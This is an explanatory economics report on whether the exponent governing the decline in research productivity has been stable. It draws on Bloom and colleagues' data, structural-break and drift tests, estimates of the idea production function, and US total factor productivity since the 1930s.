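# Is the decline in research productivity stable over time? Evidence from productivity, chips, crops, medicine and software

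## Research productivity and the exponent behind its decline

Research productivity is the rate at which a technology or an economy improves, divided by the amount of research that goes into improving it. If crop yields rise by 2% a year and 1,000 people work on raising them, each researcher accounts for 0.002 percentage points of growth a year. Over the long run this ratio usually falls. Computer chips, farm yields and economies have kept improving at roughly their old pace, or somewhat more slowly, while the number of people working to improve them has multiplied.

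Economists usually explain the fall in research productivity with a single fixed exponent, which measures how much harder further progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. Forecasters of economic growth, and lately of progress in artificial intelligence, estimate the exponent from past data and assume it will stay the same. This is reasonable if the exponent was stable in the past. The most familiar figure in this literature is the decline rate, the percentage by which research productivity falls each year, but it cannot alone establish whether the exponent was stable, as a few lines of algebra show.

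Most of the data series that economists argue over come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared progress with research effort across a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply.

### Research effort counted in people

The top of the ratio is a growth rate. For an economy, it is usually the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which economists often use to gauge the stock of useful knowledge. For a single technology, it is the growth rate of a physical measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip. An "idea" here is whatever raises the measure by a fixed percentage. In the working paper of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) conceded that a title asking whether exponential growth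 was getting harder to achieve would in some ways have been more accurate.

The denominator of the ratio is the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. This is how many people could be hired if the whole research budget went on salaries. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives an example in which a scientist earns $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, while an industry's research budget grows from $20 million to $80 million. The effective number is 1,000 in both years. If half the budget goes on equipment and materials in both years, the industry employs 500 scientists in each, so the trend is the same.

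Growth theory explains why research spending should be divided by wages rather than by a price index, even though laboratories also buy machines. Suppose that $1 million of real spending always adds the same absolute amount to the level of technology. As the level rises, that amount becomes a smaller percentage of it, so growth per real dollar falls. Growth itself need not slow, because incomes rise with technology, and a population of constant size that spends a constant share of its income on research spends more real dollars every year. Wages also rise with technology. Bloom and colleagues show that dividing spending by the wage therefore removes the spurious decline, and leaves a ratio that stays flat in the long run when a constant number of people can sustain constant percentage growth.

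Wages also partly adjust measured effort for talent. If firms hire the best researchers first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits add less to measured effort. But this adjustment depends on the wage series being accurate. Bloom and colleagues used the average income of American men with at least four years of college. As college spread to less talented students, that average may have risen more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant quality. Measured effort would then have grown too fast, and research productivity would have fallen more slowly than they calculated. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the college wage.

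### The law of motion

Growth theorists connect the rate of progress to the level of technology and the amount of research with an equation they call a law of motion. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in nearly the same form:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

A is the level of technology, and S is the effective number of researchers. Lambda (λ), the duplication exponent, is the percentage rise in new ideas when research effort at a given moment rises by 1%. It is below one if researchers repeat each other's work. Beta (β), the diminishing-returns exponent, is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% rise in A. If beta is 1, doubling A halves the growth that the same number of researchers can produce; if beta is 3, doubling A cuts that growth to an eighth. Theta (θ) sets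 the general level of research productivity. A level shift is a one-time change in theta, which makes all research more or less productive without changing either exponent.

Many papers use a different exponent, phi (φ), which belongs to the same equation written for the absolute amount of new knowledge:

yearly addition to A = θ × A^φ × S^λ

Dividing both sides by A turns the addition to A into a growth rate and lowers the exponent on A from φ to φ − 1, so β = 1 − φ. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the production of new knowledge. Economists call the effect "standing on shoulders" when φ is positive and earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, and "fishing out" when φ is negative and earlier discoveries have used up the easy finds.

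| φ | β | What a constant number of researchers produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The same percentage growth every year |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Growing yearly additions, but falling percentage growth |
| 0 | 1 | The same addition every year, and falling percentage growth |
| Below 0 | Above 1 | Shrinking yearly additions, and falling percentage growth |

Research productivity can therefore fall even when there is a standing-on-shoulders effect, and it stops falling only when phi reaches one. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy imagines culinary scientists who invent one new recipe a year. The stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten and by 1% when there are a hundred. Research productivity falls to a tenth as the stock grows tenfold, so beta is exactly one, even though no recipe takes more work than the one before.

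Critics focus on cases like this. Drawing mainly on US agriculture, Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* that the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on defining ideas as constant percentage gains. Their objection is strongest where beta is one or less, because where beta is well above one, even the absolute additions per researcher shrink. The dispute doesn't affect whether the exponent is stable, because phi is one minus beta, so if either was constant, the other was too.

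The choice of measure for A matters more. Measuring a technology by the square of A instead of A doubles its growth rate but leaves the yearly percentage fall in research productivity unchanged, which halves beta. Betas from different fields, such as one based on transistors per chip and another on bushels per acre, are therefore not on a common scale. Within a single series, squaring changes the size of beta but not whether it changed over time. Replacing a measure with its logarithm is more serious, because a beta that is constant on one scale will generally drift on the other. Erdil and colleagues point out that for measures of efficiency, it may be unclear whether the measure or its logarithm belongs in the equation.

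### A steady decline and a steady exponent

Research productivity, P for short, is the growth rate of A divided by S. Dividing the law of motion by S gives

P = θ × A^(−β) × S^(λ−1)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Differentiating with respect to time, with theta and the exponents held fixed, then gives

growth rate of P = −β × (growth rate of A) − (1 − λ) × (growth rate of S)

Each 1% advance in technology lowers research productivity by beta per cent. If lambda is below one, research productivity also falls as research effort expands, because researchers crowd each other. If lambda is one, there is no crowding, and research productivity declines at beta times the growth rate of A.

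If beta is 3 and lambda is 1, TFP growth of 1.5% a year makes research productivity fall by 4.5% a year and halve in about fifteen years. With TFP growth of 0.75%, it falls by 2.25% a year and halves in about thirty-one years. Each 1% of TFP growth reduces research productivity by 3% in both cases, so the slower decline reflects slower growth, not an easier search for ideas.

Growth can slow in this way, with the exponent fixed, because research effort grows more slowly. When beta is above zero in the law of motion, A grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of S, and λ/β is the returns to research, r. Economists call a model in which steady growth requires ever more research effort semi-endogenous. In the example, effort has to grow by 4.5% a year to keep TFP growing at 1.5%. If effort growth drops to 2.25%, TFP growth falls gradually towards 0.75%. By a formula that Jones gives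 for such transitions, the first half of the adjustment takes about eighteen years. The decline rate falls throughout those years even though the exponent stays the same.

The reverse case, in which the exponent changes but the rate of decline does not, is easier to miss. Suppose TFP growth falls smoothly from 1.5% a year to 0.75% over forty years, while research effort grows by about 2.8% a year. The growth rate then falls by about 1.7% of its own value each year, so research productivity, the ratio of TFP growth to effort, falls by about 4.5% every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Beta is that 4.5% divided by TFP growth, so it doubles from 3 to 6 over the period.

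Suppose crowding lowers lambda to 0.75 while effort grows by 4.5% a year and TFP by 1.5%. Crowding then accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the 4.5% yearly decline in research productivity, and beta is 2.25 instead of 3. The returns to research, lambda divided by beta, are one third either way. Erdil and colleagues show that when A and S both grow at steady rates, researchers can estimate only this ratio from the data, because any pair of exponents with the same ratio fits equally well.

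Bloom and colleagues set lambda to one, partly because the wage already adjusts for lower average talent and partly because economists agree on no other value. They checked their main results with 0.75. The choice affects the size of every beta they report, and it could also make beta appear to change when it hasn't. If lambda is really 0.75 and effort growth suddenly drops from 4.5% to 2.25%, the decline rate falls at once to about 3.9%, before TFP growth responds. Anyone who assumes a lambda of one will then calculate that beta has fallen from 3 to 2.6.

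Theta can distort the estimate of beta in a similar way if it drifts. Clancy's list of possible reasons for falling research productivity includes the retreat of private companies from basic science and the ageing of the scientific workforce, neither of which depends on how much people already know. Suppose that such changes lower theta by 1.5% a year, and that research productivity falls by 4.5% a year while TFP grows by 1.5%. With lambda at one, the true beta is 2, but a calculation that holds theta fixed gives 3. If theta then stopped falling, the calculated beta would drop to 2 even though the true beta was unchanged.

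### The constancy that Bloom and colleagues tested

Most of the series come from a project aimed at a different question, whether beta is zero. Many growth models, including the classic ones of the early 1990s, assume that it is. In these models, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and a subsidy that permanently increases their number permanently raises the growth rate. Jones pointed out in 1995 that this fits the US economy badly, since research effort had grown enormously but the growth rate had not risen. Defenders of the assumption replied that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers might be spread over more products while research productivity within each product stayed the same.

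Because of that reply, Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies and firms. For each field, they tested whether the ratio of progress to research effort, usually measured by the effective number of researchers, was constant. It fell in nearly every case. They could only study fields with data on both progress and research effort, so the cases are not a random sample. For instance, they wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but they couldn't add up the research behind it because it spanned too many areas, from electric generators to LEDs.

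After rejecting a beta of zero, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates beta. With lambda set to one, beta is the total fall in the log of research productivity over a series divided by the total rise in the log of A. Jones reports results ranging from 0.2 for computer chips to around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, with corn the highest. For the US economy as a whole, the published estimate is 3.1, which Erdil and colleagues compare with their own. The 2017 working paper gave 3.4, but this report uses the published figure. In terms of phi, the estimate is 0.8 for chips, well into standing on shoulders, and about −2.1 for the economy, well into fishing out.

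According to the working paper, research productivity fell faster in chips (6.8% a year) than in the economy as a whole (about 5%), but it fell less relative to progress. Chip density was growing by 35% a year and TFP by about 1.5%, so for each 1% of progress, research productivity fell by about 0.2% in chips and by more than 3% in the economy.

Bloom and colleagues did not test whether research productivity falls at a constant rate, or whether beta was the same in the early decades of a series as in the late ones. A calculation from the two ends of a series could not have shown either. If beta was 2 over the first half of the rise in log A and 4 over the second half, the endpoints give 3, the same result as if beta had been 3 throughout. Erdil and colleagues advise against the endpoint calculation for a different reason, which is that it relies on an approximation that can fail, although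 they estimate that this biases the US figure by only a few per cent. Their own more elaborate fit to the US data also gives a single beta for the whole period.

In the project's own data, research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. Bloom and colleagues remarked that ideas may at first become easier to find, then harder. If theta is fixed and lambda is one, no single positive beta can produce this pattern while health keeps improving. Either an exponent or theta changed in those years, or the measure of research was incomplete.

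## How a change in the exponent could be detected

A turn in research productivity like the one in cancer research could come from a shift in theta, a change in either exponent, or a change in the noise, the random year-to-year disturbances that occur in every real series but that the law of motion leaves out. Testing whether the exponent was stable requires distinguishing between these causes.

### Level, exponent and noise on a chart

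The most useful chart has the logarithm of research productivity on the vertical axis and the logarithm of technology on the horizontal axis. If lambda is one, the points scatter around a straight line:

log P = log θ − β × log A + noise

Beta is the steepness of the line. If theta halves, later points follow a lower, parallel line. If beta rises, the line gets steeper from then on. If the noise increases, the points scatter more widely around the same line.

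A bend also involves a change in theta, unless A equals one when beta changes. If beta alone rises at any other value of A, the line pivots around the point where A equals one, so the points jump as well as bend. Whether theta changed along with beta therefore depends on the year in which economists set an index such as TFP equal to one. The slopes on either side of the bend are the same whichever year they choose.

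Most published charts have time on the horizontal axis, which makes a level shift harder to tell from a change in the exponent. Suppose again that research effort grows by 4.5% a year, TFP grows by 1.5%, and beta is 3. If theta suddenly halves, TFP growth drops to 0.75%. Ideas then get harder to find more slowly, because TFP is growing more slowly, so growth recovers half of the loss in about 24 years. If beta instead doubles to 6, without a jump, growth falls gradually from 1.5% towards 0.75% and covers half the distance in about nine years. Twenty years after either change, TFP is growing by roughly 1% a year. The decline rate of research productivity also eventually returns to 4.5% in both cases, because in the long run it equals the growth rate of effort for any beta. The two cases differ only in the path of growth, which drops suddenly and recovers slowly in the first and falls gradually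 in the second, and a couple of recessions could hide this difference.

### Tests for a sudden break

In econometrics, a structural break is a date at which a model's parameters change. In 1960, Gregory Chow proposed the best-known test for such a break. It is for researchers who already have a date in mind, such as the start of a war.

1. Fit one line to the whole sample and add up the squared distances of the points from it. Call the total SSR(all).
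2. Fit separate lines to the points before and after the date, and add up the squared distances from each.
3. Compare the totals with the formula

F = [(SSR(all) − SSR(before) − SSR(after)) / k] / [(SSR(before) + SSR(after)) / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, but a large F means that the improvement in fit is greater than chance would explain.

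The date has to come from outside the data, because a researcher who picks the most dramatic year on the chart and then tests it will often find breaks in pure noise. The usual remedy is to calculate F for every date except those in the first and last 15% of the sample, then compare the largest value with a higher threshold. Zivot's *Lectures on Structural Change* (2003) gives the 5% thresholds for a test of one coefficient as 3.84 for a known date and 8.85 for an unknown one. F is roughly the square of the ratio of the estimated change to its standard error, so when the date is unknown the change has to reach about three standard errors instead of two.

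Zivot also tried the tests on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Each series had 200 observations. In some, after the hundredth observation, the level rose from 0 to 1, the slope rose from 1 to 3, or the standard deviation of the noise halved. In another, the slope wandered randomly throughout.

| What changed | F at the true date | F at observation 50 | Largest F | Date of largest F |
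|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 142 |
| Level | 377 | 13.0 | 377 | 101 |
| Slope | 374 | 11.0 | 374 | 101 |
| Noise | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 142 |
| Slope, by random drift | 80 | 4.1 | 113 | 77 |

The level and slope changes are clear even when the date is wrong by fifty observations. The change in noise does not affect F, as expected. In the drifting series, F peaks at observation 77 although nothing in particular happened there, so a significant break date does not prove that a sudden event occurred.

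F alone also can't distinguish a level shift from a change in slope, so Zivot tested each coefficient separately, with a 5% threshold of 0.47. After the level shift, the statistic was 13.2 for the level and 0.2 for the slope. After the slope change, it was 5.1 for the slope and 0.6 for the level, which was above the threshold even though the level had not changed. So even in a large, clean sample, a change in the exponent can look partly like a change in theta.

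Productivity researchers quickly adopted tests for breaks at unknown dates. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists these tests among three innovations that had transformed applied work on time series, and applies them to labour productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing. Most researchers now use a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that allows for several breaks, which *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains.

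1. Choose the shortest period that can count as a separate era. With 67 annual observations and a minimum of 15%, it is about ten years.
2. Fit a line to every possible segment of the series. For 67 observations there are at most 2,278.
3. For each number of breaks, find the combination of segments with the smallest total of squared distances. An algorithm does this without trying every combination.
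4. Test the hypothesis of no breaks against an unspecified number of breaks up to some maximum, usually five.
5. If that test rejects constancy, test whether adding another break to the model improves the fit enough, and continue until it does not.

Casini and Perron advise against skipping the fourth step. If an exponent rose in 1970 and returned to its old value in 1990, a search for a single break could easily miss both dates, and a researcher who adds breaks one at a time would then stop without finding either. Allowing for too few breaks can even make large changes harder to detect than small ones.

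The usual thresholds are also valid only for explanatory variables without strong trends, whereas technology and research effort both trend upwards for decades. Econometricians have worked out thresholds for trending variables, but according to Casini and Perron, tests that use them also tend to reject constancy when the variables have no stable long-run relationship. A rejection could then mean that the exponent changed or that the law of motion was the wrong equation. Disturbances that persist from year to year cause false alarms too, and smoothing makes them more persistent. Bloom and colleagues smoothed crop yields to remove the effects of weather and then averaged growth over five years. This is sensible for measuring a trend, but it makes a break harder to date.

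### Exponents that drift

Beta might never break at all. If researchers in a field gradually run out of easy problems, or gradually acquire better tools, the exponent would drift. Time-varying-parameter models represent this with an equation for the exponent itself:

β in this year = β in last year + a small random change

Beta is constant if the variance of its random changes is zero, so the task is to estimate that variance. *International Evidence on Time-Variation in Trend Labor Productivity Growth* (Wegmüller, 2016) uses a procedure by James Stock and Mark Watson. The researcher first fits a model with constant coefficients and calculates a break statistic, then simulates series with a hundred different amounts of drift in the coefficients, starting from zero. The estimate is the amount of drift at which the median break statistic of the simulated series equals that of the real series.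 The researcher then uses this amount to estimate the path of the coefficients, and draws confidence bands wide enough to cover uncertainty about the drift as well.

Wegmüller applied both approaches to growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) in 15 rich countries, mostly from 1960 to 2013. The Bai-Perron method found breaks in ten countries, and the drift model found variation in thirteen. This difference is expected, because earlier simulations had shown that break tests often miss slow, continuous drift. Neither method gave a significant result for the United States, where the p-value for drift was 0.133. Wegmüller argues that a p-value like this is evidence for constancy only to someone who already has convincing reasons to believe in it.

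These tests concern the growth rate of productivity, which is easier to study than an exponent. In the law of motion, theta, beta and lambda could all drift, and each year adds only one observation of growth. A model that lets all three drift could fit almost any history. Researchers therefore have to hold some of them fixed, and if they choose wrongly, a drift in theta will appear as a drift in beta.

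### Two trends that rise together

Even with constant exponents, the US data are nearly useless for estimating beta and lambda separately. When technology (A) and research effort (S) grow steadily, only r can be estimated. All the information about the separate exponents therefore comes from years when A and S departed from their common trend, for instance because research budgets stalled while technology kept advancing.

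TFP and the effective number of researchers moved closely together from 1948 to 2014 in the US series that Bloom and colleagues assembled. Erdil and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.974 between them. By their rule of thumb, if two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, a sample of n observations is worth only about n × (1 − ρ²) observations for separating their effects. Here that is 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3. The standard error on each exponent is more than four times what it would be if the two series were uncorrelated.

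Erdil and colleagues estimated the exponents anyway. They added random shocks to the law of motion, so that TFP could fall, and looked for the exponents that made the observed history most likely. A simple regression would have needed the logarithm of TFP growth, which is undefined when TFP falls, as it did between 1976 and 1983. They then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

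| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r, without restrictions | 0.245 | Unbounded |
| r, if λ is above zero | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The range within two standard errors of the estimate for beta runs from about 0.4 to 10.4. The corresponding values of phi run from substantial standing on shoulders (past discoveries make new ones easier) to extreme fishing out (past discoveries make new ones harder). Bloom and colleagues' published value of 3.1 is well inside the range, as is almost any other value an economist might propose.

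The estimate of the ratio r looks far more precise, but only if refits with a negative lambda are excluded. Six of the 100 refits gave a negative lambda, which would mean that more research slows progress. Because r is the ratio of two very uncertain numbers, a few such cases are enough to make its standard error meaningless. Erdil and colleagues call a negative lambda unrealistic, and removing those cases reduces the standard error to 0.056.

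They also tested whether lambda could be exactly zero, in which case the measured number of researchers would have no effect on TFP growth. The p-value was 0.13, or about 0.06 when they counted the refits in which lambda was negative, so neither method rejected zero at the usual 5% level. They concluded that the data alone are only weak evidence that this measure of research influences TFP, and that anyone who believes it does must have independent reasons.

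That is a fair reading, but the result isn't evidence that research is useless, because with the equivalent of three observations even a strong effect would be hard to distinguish from none. The measure of effort may also be a poor fit for the whole economy, since it counts spending on software, music and films but omits research done abroad. The same method gave much more precise estimates of both exponents for a chess engine, where effort and progress moved together less closely.

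### How large a change could go unseen

The standard errors show roughly how large a change in the exponent would have to be to be detectable in the US data. Suppose a researcher splits the sample in half and estimates the exponents in each half. With half as many observations, each standard error grows by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two. Taking the difference between two independent estimates increases it by the same factor again. The standard errors therefore double, to about 5 for the change in beta and about 0.11 for the change in r.

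A test at the 5% level detects a change of two standard errors about half the time and usually misses smaller ones. For beta, two standard errors is a change of 10, about twice the estimate. For r, it is about 0.22, nearly as large as r, which is 0.25.

Suppose beta doubled halfway through the period and lambda stayed the same, so that r fell from 0.25 to 0.125. Growth economists would consider this change enormous, because it would eventually halve the growth that any given expansion of research could sustain. The researcher would have about a one in five chance of detecting it, and would need roughly 400 years of equally noisy annual data to raise that chance to four in five.

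These figures apply only if the researcher knew in advance where to split the sample. If the date must also be estimated from the data, the threshold rises to about three standard errors, or 0.33, which is larger than r itself. Assuming that lambda is one, as Bloom and colleagues do, helps in estimating beta, but only a large change would be detectable. An r of 0.25 then corresponds to a beta of about 4, with a standard error of about 0.9, and beta would have to change by about 3.5 between the halves, for instance from 4 to 7.5.

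The calculation assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent and roughly normal, that the noise is equally large in both, and that lambda is positive. It also assumes that each half contains half of the information. This probably overstates the information about beta, because each half covers only part of the rise in technology, and a slope is harder to measure over a shorter range. If lambda were known and beta were estimated entirely from a steady trend in A, the standard error of the difference between the two halves' estimates would be about four times that of the full-sample estimate, instead of twice.

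Changes in productivity growth are difficult to detect even when there are no exponents to estimate. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) studied quarterly figures for output per worker, which grew by 1.4% a year on average. When growth shifted lastingly by 0.7 percentage points, half its average, a test designed to catch recent changes detected the shift within five years in only about half of simulations. Data revisions added to the difficulty, because strong evidence of a break in early 1999 disappeared when statisticians revised the GDP figures in May 2002.

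Finding no significant change in the exponent in the US series is therefore weak evidence that the exponent was constant. The 95% range for the change is more informative than whether the change is significant. If the two halves of the series gave identical estimates of r, that range would still run from about −0.22 to 0.22, which includes both no change and a halving.

### The effect of units

The choice of units can also create or remove a change in the exponent. Squaring the measure of technology does neither, because it only halves beta (from 3.1 to 1.55) and its standard error, so a break test gives the same result.

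Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn a constant exponent into a changing one. Suppose each researcher adds the same amount to some measure X every year, so that beta is one. If an analyst treats log X as the level of technology, research productivity becomes proportional to 1 / (X × log X), and the slope of the line at any point corresponds to a beta of 1 + log X. As X rises from about 2.7 to about 20, its natural logarithm rises from 1 to 3 and beta from 2 to 4. With enough data, the analyst would find strong evidence of a changing exponent, even though each researcher added as much to X at the end as at the beginning.

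A similar problem arises when progress comes in constant amounts, as it does in the main example, life expectancy. Bloom and colleagues cite a finding that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. That is growth of 0.6% a year when life expectancy is 40 and 0.3% when it is 80. If the number of medical researchers had stayed the same as life expectancy doubled from 40 to 80, their productivity would have halved measured by percentage growth but stayed constant measured in years of life gained.

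Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing units in which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing technology. Medical research has expanded many times over, while life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. A should therefore be the exponential of life expectancy, so that A's proportional growth rate is the number of years gained. Bloom and colleagues did something close to this when they measured medical progress in years of life saved. They reported how fast research productivity fell for cancer and heart disease but gave no beta for either, because its value would have depended on the units.

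## US total factor productivity since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues compared US TFP growth with research effort decade by decade from the 1930s. They took TFP growth since 1950 from the official series for private business, and growth in the 1930s and 1940s from the economist Robert Gordon. The official series treats research and other intellectual property as capital and subtracts their contribution. Bloom and colleagues added it back so that measured TFP growth would not leave out part of the effect of new ideas. They measured research effort as investment in intellectual property products divided by the wage of college-educated workers. Their last period is longer than a decade, running from 2000 to 2014.

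Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. TFP growth slowed by a factor of only 41/23, or about 1.8, and the rest of the fall in research productivity comes from the growing number of researchers. Any error in the measured growth rate of effort changes the estimated rate of decline by the same amount.

### Three eras

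Bloom and colleagues also report that research productivity fell by a factor of 8.0 between the 1960s and the 2000s, and by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. These factors split the 41-fold fall into three periods: the 1930s to the 1960s, the 1960s to the 1980s, and the 1980s to the 2000s. The yearly rate of decline in each period is the logarithm of that period's factor divided by the number of years between the midpoints of its first and last decades, with 2007 as the midpoint of the 2000s.

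| | Fall in research productivity | Years | Decline per year | TFP growth per year | Implied beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 41 / 8.0 = 5.1-fold | 30 | 5.4% | 2.17% | 2.5 |
| 1960s to 1980s | 8.0 / 1.7 = 4.7-fold | 20 | 7.7% | 1.38% | 5.6 |
| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 22 | 2.4% | 1.07% | 2.2 |

With lambda set to one, beta is the rate at which research productivity declines divided by TFP growth. The growth rates in the table come from a fitted line. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) fits this line to a long US series in which TFP equals 1 in 1890. The line reaches about 1.75 in 1933 and then rises by 0.057 a year, to about 1.86 in 1935, 3.57 in 1965, 4.71 in 1985 and 5.97 in 2007. Over the whole period, the same method gives a beta of 3.2, close to the published 3.1.

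The individual figures are rough. If TFP growth averaged 1.5% over the whole period, the figure Bloom and colleagues give, the beta for the 1930s to the 1960s is 2.9 instead of 2.5. The beta of 5.6 is probably too low, because the line runs straight through the slow growth of the 1970s. Philippon fitted a declining trend to a different postwar series, by John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. That trend gives a beta of 5.1 for the 1960s to the 1980s and 2.5 after that. On either series, beta seems to have roughly doubled and then fallen by half or more.

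This is a large difference for a forecaster. To sustain TFP growth of 1% a year, research effort has to grow by 5.6% a year if beta is 5.6, but by only 2.2% if beta is 2.2.

### Chance, or a change in the exponent

Decade averages of TFP growth are noisy. Philippon puts the standard deviation of annual growth since the Second World War at 1.5 percentage points. If the years are independent, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, or about 40% of trend growth in the 1980s. The 1980s average is also the end point for the earlier decline in research productivity and the starting point for the later one. If growth in that decade was low by chance, the earlier decline would appear too fast and the later one too slow, which is the pattern in the table.

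These errors imply a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points for the gap between 7.7% and 2.4%. The gap is 5.3 points, or only 1.2 standard errors. Growth became steadier after 1980, but even if annual growth had a standard deviation of 1 point from then on, the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors. Estimates for the 1930s are less certain still, because annual growth before the war had a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

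If the differences are real, they could come from either two changes in the exponent beta, from 2.5 up to 5.6 and back down to 2.2, or a single shift in the level, theta. With beta at 2.4 throughout, research productivity should have roughly halved between the 1960s and the 1980s, as TFP rose by about a third, but it fell 4.7-fold. A drop in theta of a little under 60% during those years would explain the gap, and the same beta would then fit the decades before and after. The level shift is the simpler explanation because it needs one change instead of two.

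The 1.7-fold fall in research productivity between the 1980s and the 2000s was also uneven. Productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. It then fell by slightly more than 1.7-fold between the 1990s and the 2000s, at a rate of at least 4.4% a year. As with cancer research, a fixed positive beta cannot produce the earlier rise on its own, so either theta increased in the 1990s or the rise was due to luck.

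Slower growth in research effort also helps explain the slower decline in research productivity after the 1980s. TFP growth was about the same in the 1980s and the 2000s, so the whole 1.7-fold fall in research productivity reflects rising effort, which must have grown by about 2.4% a year. Over the previous fifty years, effort had grown 13.5-fold, or 5.2% a year. A fixed exponent would therefore produce a lower decline rate after the 1980s in the long run.

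### Break dates in productivity growth

Economists have searched for decades for breaks, or sudden changes, in US productivity growth, and they usually date them to 1973, the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Most of their tests use labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, so a break in it is not always a break in TFP.

| Approximate date | Change | Best evidence | Main weakness |
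|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Slowdown | Break test on output per hour, 1950–2004, with a break in the second quarter of 1973 | Disappears in other samples |
| Mid-1990s | Acceleration | Several break tests and regime-switching models for labour productivity, with dates from 1995 to 1998 | Some series have no break |
| Mid-2000s | Slowdown | Break test on TFP adjusted for capacity use, 1973–2013, with a break in the first quarter of 2005 | Few formal tests |

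The 1973 slowdown is the most famous of these and perhaps the least robust. The date comes from Fernald. Wegmüller found no US break between 1960 and 2013, and notes that Luca Benati tested twelve US series and found a break only in manufacturing. According to Wegmüller, the results depend heavily on the sample period and the data revision used.

*What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) collected the formal tests for the later dates. Eleven studies tested for an acceleration in the 1990s, and most found one. But Benati found it in output per hour for the business sector and not for the nonfarm business sector, although the two are nearly the same. Fernald dated it to 1997 when he measured output by expenditure and to 1995 by income. James Kahn and Robert Rich used a model in which productivity growth switches between a high and a low state. It uses consumption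 and wages to help separate lasting changes from the business cycle. They dated the acceleration to 1997 because their model treats the strong growth of 1996 as cyclical.

Only two of the studies in Murray's table date the slowdown of the mid-2000s, and only Fernald's includes a test on TFP. Kahn and Rich date the labour productivity slowdown to 2004, but only with figures that the government revised in August 2011. With the earlier figures, their model showed a brief dip and no lasting change. Official TFP growth fell from 1.75% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.51% in 2004–2015, and this drop accounted for 61% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

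Li and Mendieta-Muñoz (2018), in *Are long-run output growth rates falling?*, summarise recent research as evidence that growth declined gradually rather than suddenly. They modelled long-run growth in the G7 countries, allowing both the growth rate and its volatility to drift, and estimated that most of the fall came before the financial crisis of 2008.

If the breaks are real, they suggest level shifts, because a change in beta alone would have altered growth only gradually. The dates would also explain the pattern across the three eras. The 1960s and the 1980s lie on either side of the 1973 slowdown, so the fall between them looks steep. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, TFP growth sped up and then slowed, and the two changes largely cancelled out. The last decline rate also depends on the window, because 2000 to 2014 combines a few years of fast growth with ten slow years after 2004. Using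 only the slow years would raise the rate from 2.4% to between 4% and 5%.

Growth since then has been higher but erratic. TFP in private nonfarm business rose by a preliminary 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). For earlier years, the St. Louis Fed's FRED page *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* gives 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024. The average for 2023 to 2025 is 1.3%, well above the rate for 2004–2015, but a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the difference is not evidence of another break.

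The figures for early 2026 also don't show whether growth has revived. They cover only labour productivity, and Quartz (2026) reported that the government had cut its estimate for the first quarter from an annual rate of 0.8% to 0.3%.

### Additive growth

Philippon draws a more radical conclusion from the same history. Economists see a slowdown in TFP, he argues, because they expect it to grow by a constant percentage. In his account it grows by a constant amount:

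TFP this year = TFP last year + b + noise

With TFP in 1947 set to 1, b, the amount added each year, is about 0.0245. Growth starts at 2.45%, but by the late 1980s TFP has doubled and the same amount is only about 1.2%. The percentage falls every year even though the yearly increase has not shrunk. Living standards can still rise by increasing amounts, because higher TFP also leads firms to invest in more capital.

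Philippon tested this by forecasting. He fitted an additive model (a straight line) and an exponential model to TFP from 1947 to 1983, and both fitted well. He then extended them to 2019. Actual TFP stayed close to the straight line and fell far below the exponential curve. In a longer exercise, he re-estimated the trend every year from 1900 and forecast ten and twenty years ahead. The typical error at ten years was 8.6% of average TFP for the additive model and 10.7% for the exponential model. At twenty years, the errors were 14.5% and 20.9%.

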